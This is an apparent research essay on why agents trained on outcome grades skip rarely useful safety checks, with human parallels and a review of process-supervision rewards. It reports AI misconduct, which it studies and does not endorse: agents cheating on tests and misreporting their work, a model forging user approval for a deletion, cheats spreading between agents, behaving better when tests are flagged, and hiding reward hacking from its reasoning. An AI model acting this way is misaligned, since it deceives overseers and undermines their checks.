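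Agents in that study often stopped once their own tests passed, even though the tests repeated the agents' misreading of the specification. Others saw signs of a fault and explained them away. One agent broke the written standard by reversing the order of a command's arguments to match its own test. Another dismissed 11 warnings from its own type checker as acceptable. On failed steps, six of the nine models typically used only about a quarter to a third of the available time, so lack of time does not explain why they stopped checking.

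Some false reports look less innocent. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the permission check ran on a quotation that the model had made up and attributed to the user.

A false report can also hide cheating from the people counting it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. The author calls the test very tentative. Peralice at first took some of the flagged cases for grading errors because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but the numbers in the code differed from those in the account. On one task, adding a line that described the environment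 as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, so low rates in an obvious test may not hold elsewhere.

None of these studies compares the number of false reports by the same model before and after outcome-graded training. Anthropic's comparison across releases does show that such training does not necessarily increase false reports. Their rate over each model's full training mix fell from about 0.45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.20 percent for Fable 5. But the mix of tasks changed between releases, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

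### Copying a cheat within a session

An agent can also start cheating without any change to its parameters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code that broke the instructions could pass. The design follows ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues that creates conflicts between a task's specification and its tests. An honest agent had to either submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

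Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled each code submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. In one experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

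Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because acceptance works as permission and because the record shows a method that passes. The second reason would explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

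Even without an example to copy, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents who saw an empty record and were not given that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Telling an agent how its work will be graded can therefore weaken a rule stated in the same instructions.

Vaid used released models with fixed parameters, so this is imitation within a session and not training. Much of the effect also stayed within the session. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 percent.

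The weak effect of rejection is not evidence that penalties fail in training. A rejected entry stays in the shared record, where other agents can copy it, whereas a low reward makes the rejected behaviour less likely. Contagion could still matter in training if agents share a record during rollouts, because cheats would then appear in more rollouts and the algorithm could reinforce them.

### How far reward hacking and neglect are the same problem

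One could object that reward hacking does not belong in an account of neglected checks, because it is a wrongful act rather than an omission. An agent gains reward by tampering with a test, but it may gain nothing by forgetting to confirm a backup.

Reward hacking and the loss of safety checks share a cause, since the grade leaves out how the agent reached the result. They also overlap when an agent ignores a failed check or claims one that it never ran. Training on one might affect the other. Jiang and colleagues and Vaid both cite Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that the effects of learned hacking can extend to other tasks. A later reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, ran some of the same evaluations on another model that had learned to hack and found no misaligned behaviour, so the effects don't always spread. Neither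 result shows whether an agent that learns to hack also becomes less likely to make harmless routine checks.

The objection is right about remedies, because monitors for hacking flag suspicious actions and an omitted check leaves none to flag. The seven behaviours that the Qwen Team tracked are all actions, such as retrieving a solution or altering a test. Jiang and colleagues likewise label tampering, hard-coded answers and similar shortcuts. An agent that deletes a database without looking for a backup would pass both monitors, and hiding the tests or blocking the network would not make it look for one.

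Rewarding an agent for safety checks, so that it doesn't neglect them, can lead it to fake them instead. It can run a test that cannot fail, or state that a backup exists without looking. The reward has to depend on evidence that the agent cannot simply supply itself, such as the log of its commands and the state of the backup.

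## How people come to skip safety steps that rarely matter

People also stop making checks that rarely find a problem, even when they could lose their money or their lives if something fails. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied this for decades. Their findings apply to AI agents to the extent that agents learn the way people do.

### Choosing by experience

In one laboratory problem, people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One always loses 3 points. The other loses 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 3.2. The first button resembles a safety check, since it costs a little every time and avoids a rare, larger loss. Barron and Erev (2003) told people nothing about the odds but showed them the result of each choice. Over 400 choices, people took the gamble 60 percent of the time. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence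 of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, list this result with three others from the same study:

| Safe button | Risky button | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 60% |
| Gain 9 | 90% chance of gaining 10 | 56% |
| Lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | 37% |

In all four rows, people leaned towards the button that gave the better result most of the time. A tendency to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses could explain the first two rows, but the last two show the opposite.

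People who read the odds choose differently from people who learn them by experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices involving rare outcomes. Half saw the odds in writing. The other half could try each option as often as they liked, at no cost, before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who tried the options. Only 25 students in each group faced this problem, but other studies also find a gap. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) report an average of 18.7 percentage points across studies of this design when one option is safe and the other risky.

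One proposed cause is that people see too few cases. The students tried the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. When one button had a 10 percent chance of paying 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw it pay that amount. A small sample is more likely to understate how often a rare event happens than to overstate it. An event with a 10 percent chance occurs twice in 20 tries on average, but about 39 percent of people would see it less often than that, and about 32 percent would see it more often.

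The other proposed cause is that people rely on only a few of the cases they have seen, often the latest. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose between a button with a sure loss of 3 and a button with a 15 percent chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. After every round, the screen showed the results of both buttons, so students saw the rare losses even when they pressed the safe one. They still gambled in 74 percent of 100 rounds. They gambled in 56 percent of the rounds just after a loss on the risky button and 77 percent of the others.

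In the second half of the experiment, participants put the chance of the loss at 27 percent on average, although it had occurred in about 16 percent of rounds. They still gambled even more than before. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the danger but chose as if they underestimated it.

Relying on a few remembered cases could produce such choices. In Barron and Erev's problem, someone who recalls five random results from the risky button will find no loss among them 59 percent of the time, and the gamble will then look better. This is close to the observed 60 percent partly by luck, since the assumption of five results is arbitrary.

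Giving people written odds may not help much once they also have experience. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, described all the payoffs of a game to groups of four players, who then played it repeatedly. A reckless option gained 1 point in 98 percent of cases and lost 60 points in the rest, for an average loss of 0.22 points. A responsible option paid 0 as long as nobody in the group was reckless. Players chose the reckless option 91 percent of the time.

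That figure overstates their disregard for rare losses, because a single reckless player exposed the whole group to the loss of 60, and being responsible then averaged −1.20. Clearer evidence comes from a second version of the game, which added an option that usually gained 2 but lost 19 about 10 percent of the time. This option averaged less than the responsible one whatever the other players did, yet players chose it 62 percent of the time.

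### Safety devices and seat belts

Car radios with detachable front panels are a real example. A thief has little use for a radio without its panel, but the owner has to remove the panel at every stop. Plonsky and colleagues describe a finding by Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) that most buyers of new cars in Israel in the late 1990s paid extra for such a radio, and that most had stopped detaching the panel after two weeks. They decided to buy the radio once, because of a risk they had heard of, but they had to repeat the small chore of detaching the panel every day, usually without experiencing a theft.

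In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave a similar explanation of why so few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers who skipped the belt were therefore rewarded with a little saved effort on almost every trip, while wearing it brought some discomfort and no visible benefit. Over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving, these odds add up to a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury.

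Slovic and colleagues told one group of volunteers the accident odds for a single car trip and another group the odds for a lifetime of driving. In the first group, 10 percent expected the information to change their seat belt use, while 39 percent of the second group expected to wear belts more. But the researchers also told the first group that belts were unnecessary and the second that they were important, so the odds alone may not explain the difference. The study recorded only what people expected to do.

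The severity of a rare loss seems to influence people less than its frequency. Slovic and colleagues describe a farm-management game in which players could insure against several hazards with the same expected loss, for $500 each. 33 percent of players insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing the whole farm, while 73 percent insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980.

People who skip a precaution often approve of it. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Seat Belt Reminders* cites a 1999 study of drivers who did not wear belts. Only 2.5 percent of them opposed belts, and they usually said that the trip was short or that they forgot. A Swedish working group concluded that education would achieve little and that cars should remind people on each trip.

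### The Bedford crash

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people aboard died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft. The manufacturer's checklist includes moving the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the problem. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the two pilots had made a complete check before only 2 of their previous 175 takeoffs and a partial check before 16 others.

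The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) shows that eight of the 18 checks, including both complete ones, came in the first 14 takeoffs, and the other ten came in the next 161. The share of takeoffs with any check fell from 57 to 6 percent. This suggests the pilots were gradually losing the habit, but they had already flown together for years when the recording began, so they may have dropped the check long before and briefly resumed it.

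The controls moved normally on every earlier takeoff in the record, so skipping a check had no visible consequence. The NTSB suggests that pilots who never see a check find a fault come to consider it less important and turn their effort to other goals. It calls the growing gap between written procedure and practice "procedural drift". It acknowledges that it had little hard evidence about these pilots' motives, since neither survived.

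The operating company had threatened to dismiss pilots who ignored its procedures, but it had no way to catch them. It did not review flight data, and the chief pilot responsible for compliance was one of the two men. An outside audit in 2012 found that pilots used checklists properly during annual simulator tests, but the auditors did not observe a flight. The aircraft also had a defective mechanical stop. It should have kept the throttles almost closed while the lock was on, but it let them move three to four times as far as intended.

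At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) looked for the same omission elsewhere. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62 percent of flights and no check before 2.03 percent. More than four in five flights had a complete check, so the Bedford pilots were far from typical. But the true rate of omission may be higher, because only about 1 percent of business operators monitored their flight data, and those operators were probably more careful than the rest.

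News of the crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 percent before the accident and 1.47 percent after the preliminary report. Part of that fall may be unrelated to the crash, since an unusually high rate in January 2013, 6.29 percent, raised the earlier average. By the end of 2015, the rate was back to about 2 percent. The share of flights with a partial check showed no clear change.

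### Missing what is rarely there

A person can also keep making a check but do it less thoroughly. Psychologists see this when people search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

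Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers that appeared among their ordinary clinical cases. When the same images appeared in a set where cancer was common, they missed 12 percent. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

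Some of this is a reasonable response to the odds. If half of all bags contain a weapon and every error counts equally, a screener should report a weapon whenever the image is likelier with one than without one. If only 1 percent of bags contain a weapon, the screener should report one only when the image is at least 99 times likelier with a weapon than without. This stricter standard misses more weapons but produces fewer errors in total. But if a missed weapon is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the screener should report weapons as readily as when half the bags contain them.

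People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of common targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, and it also produced more false alarms. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards were distributed unequally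 than when they were distributed equally, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than the reward.

### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how a whole organization can come to accept a danger. She used it in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Out of this world* summarises the case. Engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but the organization accepted the erosion because it had not yet caused a disaster.

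Challenger therefore differs from Bedford, where the pilots didn't look, because people at NASA found a fault and came to treat it as normal. The coding agent that dismissed 11 warnings from its own type checker is a closer parallel to Challenger than an agent that never ran the type checker.

Such practices can spread by example. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking* describes pilots who were told to take off and see how bad the weather was. When nothing went wrong, the group came to expect such takeoffs. One pilot reasoned that if the chief pilot could fly in those conditions, so could he.

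Some safety researchers do not treat departures from procedure as decay. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of workers who make radioactive medicines, found that they had added their own steps for handling leaks and other problems that the written procedure did not cover. It criticizes audits because they can identify such departures without revealing why people made them. Other researchers look for the causes of accidents in the design of the system. *It's time to step it up* outlines one such theory, normal accident theory, which focuses on how complex a system is and how tightly its parts depend on one another.

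Hindsight also biases accident investigations. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find warnings that people had learned to ignore, but nobody investigates the organizations that ignored similar warnings and had no accident. Data from ordinary operations avoid this bias. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49 percent of which included at least one intentional departure from procedure. Most such departures evidently end safely, which is why they can persist and why drift alone is a poor predictor of an accident.

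### Where the comparison with agents holds

People and agents under outcome-graded training both repeat what has worked, but they weigh results differently. Suppose the button problem were a GRPO task. Half the rollouts in each group press each button, and all the gambles in a group have the same result, just as all rollouts of a database task have the same missing backup. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, gambling has an advantage of +1.5 in 90 percent of groups and −14.5 in the rest. The average is −0.1, so training slowly makes the safe button more likely, whereas most people come to prefer the gamble. With the division, the advantages become +1 and −1 and the average is +0.8, so training makes the gamble more likely, and would do so even if the rare loss were 3,200 points. Standard GRPO therefore closely resembles the human preference for whatever works most of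 the time, but versions without the division do not.

Rare feedback affects both people and agents, but agents usually get more feedback. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases, a pilot has a 1.7 percent chance of meeting it in 175 takeoffs. A training set of 5,545 tasks, like the one in *CodeMidas*, has a 43 percent chance of including it. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, whereas a pilot cannot repeat a takeoff to find out what a check would have changed. Training can therefore partly make up for the small samples that mislead people, but not when a hazard is too rare to appear in the training set.

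People and agents are less alike in what they give up to make a check. People always spend time and attention on it, but an agent may lose no reward, as was probably true in the *CodeMidas* training.

People also have reasons to check that do not depend on results, such as knowing what a rule is for and fearing injury. These motives were not enough to make the Bedford pilots check, although their own lives were at risk, but they may help explain why most business flights still had a complete check that almost never found a fault. A model's training data may include the same reasons, and its prompt may contain the rule, but an update depends only on the reward. If the harm does not lower the grade, the agent has less incentive to check than the people in the button experiments, who lost points with every rare loss. Those experiments are therefore a guide only to hazards that the grader detects.

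The influence of colleagues has only a partial counterpart in model training. The NTSB notes that large airlines regularly pair pilots who have not met, which makes it harder for a crew to develop its own bad habits. The Bedford pilots flew almost exclusively with each other. Two copies of one model share all their trained habits, so having one supervise the other may resemble the Bedford crew more than an airline's. Agents can also copy each other within a session, as Vaid found with cheating, but ordinary GRPO training does not require such contact.

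### Which predictions carry over

The best-supported prediction is that agents will check more if hazards are more common in training. Short periods when targets were common helped human searchers, and adding unanswerable problems to training restored "I don't know" answers in the study by Shi and colleagues. But people adjust to how common a target is while they work, whereas an agent's parameters don't change during use. Meeting more hazards in use would therefore not restore a lost check, except perhaps within a session in which the agent could see those hazards.

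Telling an agent how bad a failure would be is unlikely to protect a check that training discourages. People gambled even though they overestimated the rare loss, and Llama 3.1 attempted transfers when it had tools that it never recommended when it had none. Raising the penalty for a rare failure should work better on agents than on people, but only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the penalty.

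A small, regular benefit may do more. At a nursing home, Plonsky and colleagues had a contact-tracing app save employees a little time each day, and the share using it more than tripled for at least four weeks. In standard GRPO, even a tiny bonus for checking could have a large effect, for the same reason that a tiny length penalty can.

It is less certain that agents will become careful after a failure and then relax, as people did in the button experiments. In training, this should happen only if checking reduces reward between failures. If it doesn't, agents should check more often after each rare failure and, apart from random drift, continue at that higher rate.

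Lapses of attention probably do not carry over from people to AI agents. An agent can still overlook a warning in a long output, but there is no reason to expect boredom to be the cause.

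## Process supervision: paying for the steps

A developer who wants an agent to keep making a rarely useful check can reward the check itself, without waiting for a rare failure to lower the grade. Process supervision does this by scoring the steps of an attempt as well as, or instead of, its result. An agent that looks for a backup could then earn something for looking even in the 99 tasks out of 100 where the backup exists. Whether it does depends on where the step scores come from. There are three main sources:

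- A process reward model is a second AI model that reads an attempt and scores each step, usually after training on steps that people or programs have labelled.
- A rule engine is an ordinary program that compares each action with fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting anything before looking for a backup.
- A contribution estimate measures how much a step changed the agent's chance of success.

### Learned step scores

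Process supervision of language models began with mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, with fewer labels. But grading final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them, and to get sound reasoning behind the correct answers, they needed feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. A process reward model trained on these judgments was better at picking correct solutions from many candidates than a model trained on final answers.

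Lightman and colleagues used their model to choose among finished solutions. Using such a model as a training reward is riskier, because the model being trained can learn to produce steps that score well without being correct. DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them for three reasons. General reasoning is hard to divide into steps, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, as Li and Shi recount. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, also used no step scores because it had no reliable way to verify intermediate progress.

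Steps are usually harder to judge in agent tasks than in mathematical reasoning. A reader can verify a line of algebra on the spot, but the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that the value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and that the value of asking the user for clarification is subjective. These difficulties concern whether a step was useful. Checking the command log to see whether an agent looked for a backup before deleting something is much easier. Li and Shi build their method on this difference, since a program can often detect a bad move with little computation even when it cannot determine whether the agent is making progress.

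A learned scorer can also overlook a missing check because there is no step to mark as wrong. To catch the omission, it has to evaluate a later action, such as a deletion, against all the steps before it. When Li and Shi had a model judge its own attempts, it flagged violations that were evident in a single action but almost never flagged the agent for overwriting a file without reading it first. Neither giving the judge the rules nor using a larger model helped.

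Learned scores still have advantages. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets step scores from an existing model instead of training one to produce them. Agents trained with these scores learned in far fewer iterations than agents trained with GRPO, and reached their goals in fewer steps, on shopping tasks and on household tasks of up to fifty steps. When a fixed rule replaced the model, the agents gamed it with actions that did nothing for the task, so a rule is not necessarily safer than a learned scorer. But faster progress towards a goal is poor evidence that an agent makes checks that seldom affect the goal.

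### Why credit for contribution misses a rare check

A step's contribution is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. The VinePPO method estimates these chances by letting the agent continue several times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this impractical for long coding tasks. An attempt with 60 steps and three continuations per step would need 180 extra partial attempts.

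Even a perfect estimate would give a rarely needed check little credit. Suppose an agent checks for a backup half the time, makes one if it finds none, and never fails in any other way, and suppose the grader detects lost data.

| | Backup exists (99% of tasks) | Backup missing (1% of tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Contribution of checking first | 0 | +0.5 | +0.005 |
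| Contribution of deleting unchecked | 0 | −0.5 | −0.005 |

On average, checking scores 0.01 more than not checking, which is exactly qΔ, the value of the check under outcome grading. Contribution scores remove some noise, since an unrelated typing error later in the attempt no longer counts against the check, so the algorithm may need fewer attempts to learn. But they don't increase the check's average value, and if the grader doesn't detect lost data, every number in the last two rows is zero.

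Other ways of measuring contribution have the same weakness. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) weights a step of mathematical reasoning by an estimate of how much information it adds about the answer. A check that confirms what the agent already expected adds very little. If 99 backups in 100 exist, finding one provides about 0.0145 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for finding it missing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes methods that judge an action after seeing the outcome, and others that use information available only during training. If that outcome or information shows that the backup exists, either kind of method could easily rate the check as unnecessary.

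*Verifiable Memory* (2026) comes closer to rewarding rarely needed checks. It scores the whole attempt and also uses a separate verifier to judge whether each command is relevant, grounded, useful and faithful in its situation. An agent could then earn credit for looking before it deletes, provided the verifier counts precaution as useful.

One well-known kind of step reward cannot make an outcome-neutral check worthwhile at all. Li and Shi cite a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues about potential-based shaping, in which the developer gives each situation a number Φ, its potential, and pays

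bonus for a step = Φ after the step − Φ before the step

Without discounting, these bonuses add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. In the standard form, all finished attempts end with the same potential, so every attempt at a task gets the same total bonus. If confirming the backup raises Φ by 0.1, the agent loses that 0.1 before it finishes. The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change which policy is best. This protects the developer from accidentally rewarding something useless. But if skipping the check was best before, it still is. To protect the check, a developer has to change the ranking of the attempts.

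### Scoring a test by the faults it would catch

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* changes that ranking by planting faults. The agent writes a repair and a test for it. A program then alters the repair to introduce faults, and runs the agent's test on these variants and on wrong repairs from other rollouts of the same task. Variants that still pass the hidden tests don't count as wrong. The agent can therefore earn reward for a good test even if its own repair has no faults.

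The reward for the attempt is

3 × correct repair + 1 × verification + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × reproducing the bug first

The verification score is the share of wrong variants that the test detects, plus 0.5 if it detects them all. The agent loses 0.5 if its test accepts its own wrong repair, and 0.25 if the test rejects a correct one. Without the two small terms, a correct repair scores 3.75 with a test that detects six of eight variants, and 3 with an empty test. The weights ensure that every correct repair still scores higher than every wrong one.

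The method also gives extra credit to individual assertions, the conditions that a test requires to hold. Assertions that detect the same variant share the credit for it, so an assertion gets more credit for detecting a variant that the others miss. The next table compares agents trained from the same starting checkpoint, on the same issues, with equal numbers of updates and rollouts. Precision is the share of correct repairs among those that the agent's tests accept.

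| Reward in training | Issues solved at first attempt | Precision of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct repairs only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus a score for the test as a whole | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Plus credit for each assertion (full method) | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full method, assertion credit spread evenly | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| Full method, assertion credit shuffled | 40.0% | 31.5% |

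The full method's precision was 13.2 points higher than that of training on correct repairs alone, and scoring the test as a whole accounted for 9.9 of those points. Spreading the assertion credit evenly brought precision back to about the level of whole-test scoring, and shuffling the credit among assertions did worse than giving none. Scoring steps can therefore do harm if the credit goes to the wrong steps.

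The gain in solved issues is less certain than the gain in precision. The full method solved 3.4 percentage points more issues than correctness-only training, or about nine of the 270 test issues. Outcome grading also looks somewhat better when measured by the share of wrong repairs that the agent's tests rejected. On a fixed collection of labelled repairs, correctness-only training raised this share from 73 to 78 percent and the full method raised it to 87.4 percent, so the outcome reward alone achieved about a third of the improvement.

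Much of the improvement came from tests that could fail. Before training, the median test contained no assertions, so it would have accepted any repair. After training, it contained 11. This kind of score is therefore harder to satisfy with tests that check nothing than a reward for running a test would be. It still has to be balanced against the outcome reward. When the researchers lowered the weight on correct repairs, precision rose to 43.2 percent, but the share of issues solved fell to 38.9 percent.

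A developer could score a backup check in a similar way, by rerunning the agent's check in a copy of the environment with the backup removed to see whether it detects the loss. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones. The trained tests rejected 91 percent of the wrong variants made with familiar methods, but only 74 percent of the wrong repairs that other models had written naturally.

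### Scoring actions against a solver

For some tasks, a program can work out the best action at every step. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used such programs to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. An action earns +1 if it is among the best actions the solver finds, 0 if it is legal but not among the best, and −1 if it is illegal. At each step the model proposes four actions, and the training algorithm compares them only with one another. The game then continues with one of the highest-scoring actions.

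The trained model solved 80.6 percent of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0 percent after GRPO on outcomes and none after VinePPO. It also did better on Sokoban (28.4 percent, against 12.2 and 6.8) and Minesweeper (32.6 percent, against 4.2 and 3.0). The methods used different amounts of computation. The reported spreads come from repeated tests of a single trained model, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

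A Minesweeper solver can reward caution that turns out to be unnecessary. It calculates the chance of a mine under each square using only what the player can see, and scores a certainly safe square higher than a guess. A reckless guess therefore earns less than a safe move even if it hits nothing. By the same standard, deleting data without looking for a backup would be a poor move even when the backup exists.

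Which steps earn reward also depends on the solver's goal. In Sokoban, only moves on a shortest path to the solution earn +1, so a similar solver for database work might not reward checking the backups, because the check adds a step. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a reliable solver, which most agent work lacks. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, they used the choices of an expert language model instead and still improved on outcome-only GRPO. An agent trained this way would learn to make a rare check only if the expert makes it.

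### Penalties and the inaction problem

The rule engine that Li and Shi use needs no judgment about the best action. It attaches each penalty or credit to the tokens of the action concerned, and they normalize these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither drowns out the other. From their experiments, including the one in which this approach cut destructive commands almost sixfold, they draw four design rules:

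1. Penalize specific bad actions, not a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure that the correct action occurs in training and that the agent cannot fake it.

The first three rules guard against an agent that learns to do nothing. An idle agent breaks no rules, so if penalties are the only reward, idleness earns the highest possible score. If success also earns 1, acting is better than doing nothing only when

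p > λ × v

where p is the chance of success, λ is the penalty for each violation and v is the average number of violations. With λ at 0.1 and two violations per attempt, acting pays only if the agent succeeds more than a fifth of the time. An outcome reward may therefore not be enough early in training on a hard task. GRPO can make this worse. If four rollouts in a group each break one rule and fail, and the other four stop immediately and also fail, dividing by the standard deviation gives stopping an advantage of +1 however small the penalty is.

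Li and Shi tested penalties in theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model. A penalty for failed proof steps, with no reward for anything else, reduced success to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in only one run. Every reward scheme without penalties avoided it in all three. Failed steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so penalizing them is a harsher test than penalizing a dangerous command would be.

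A similar collapse occurred in simulated airline customer service. Under general rules such as confirming before a call, the agent learned within a few iterations to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own policy prevented the collapse, but on average the agent still did no better than with outcome rewards alone. It still had difficulty working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which no general rule could specify.

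A developer can penalize an action taken without the check that should have come before it, even though the first design rule seems to forbid penalizing the skipped check itself, since skipping is an omission. An agent that deletes without looking for a backup loses reward for the deletion, while an agent that never deletes anything receives no such penalty. The outcome reward then encourages the agent to finish the job, and the credit for checking encourages it to look first.

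*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) takes the opposite view of credits from Li and Shi. One part of its reward contains only penalties, because an agent could learn to hack a credit. The penalties cover the third repetition of a command in a row, intermediate turns without any action, and commands that only print fixed text. The last of these would penalize an agent that prints "backup found" without looking. This conflicts with Li and Shi less than it seems to, since these penalties are one part of a larger reward and mostly discourage padding, for which there is no correct action to credit.

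Credits need limits. If every look at the backups earned 0.05, an agent could earn as much from 20 looks as from completing the task. Li and Shi give credit only when an action meets an outstanding obligation, so further looks earn nothing. They also phase out both penalties and credits once the agent complies, because continued pressure led to bloated attempts in one set of tasks. Phasing out the credit may be unwise for a rare check. If outcome-graded training continues afterward, the agent's habit of checking can drift again, and training will remove it if checking lowers reward.

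Under the fourth rule, Li and Shi add a few scripted demonstrations, because an agent that never makes the check cannot earn credit for it. They also warn against letting a learned judge decide whether the agent complied. In a customer-service experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared a fixed rule with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained on its verdicts committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained under the fixed rule committed 0.38 violations per episode and had an average success rate of 0.33.

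The judge failed even when it stayed fixed during training, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to its false reports. The evidence is thin, however. A success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is consistent with one fully successful run and two complete failures, so the fixed rule may not have worked reliably either.

Writing a rule for every check would take a lot of work. On a set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced their handwritten rules with three general ones, based on error codes and on whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something, and training was almost as efficient. Such general rules could require an agent to read a file before overwriting it, but would probably miss a requirement that depends on the user, such as getting approval from a particular manager.

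### Scoring what the model writes

Process supervision can also make an agent's conduct harder to see if the scores depend on what the agent writes about its actions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

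During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it compares only two runs.

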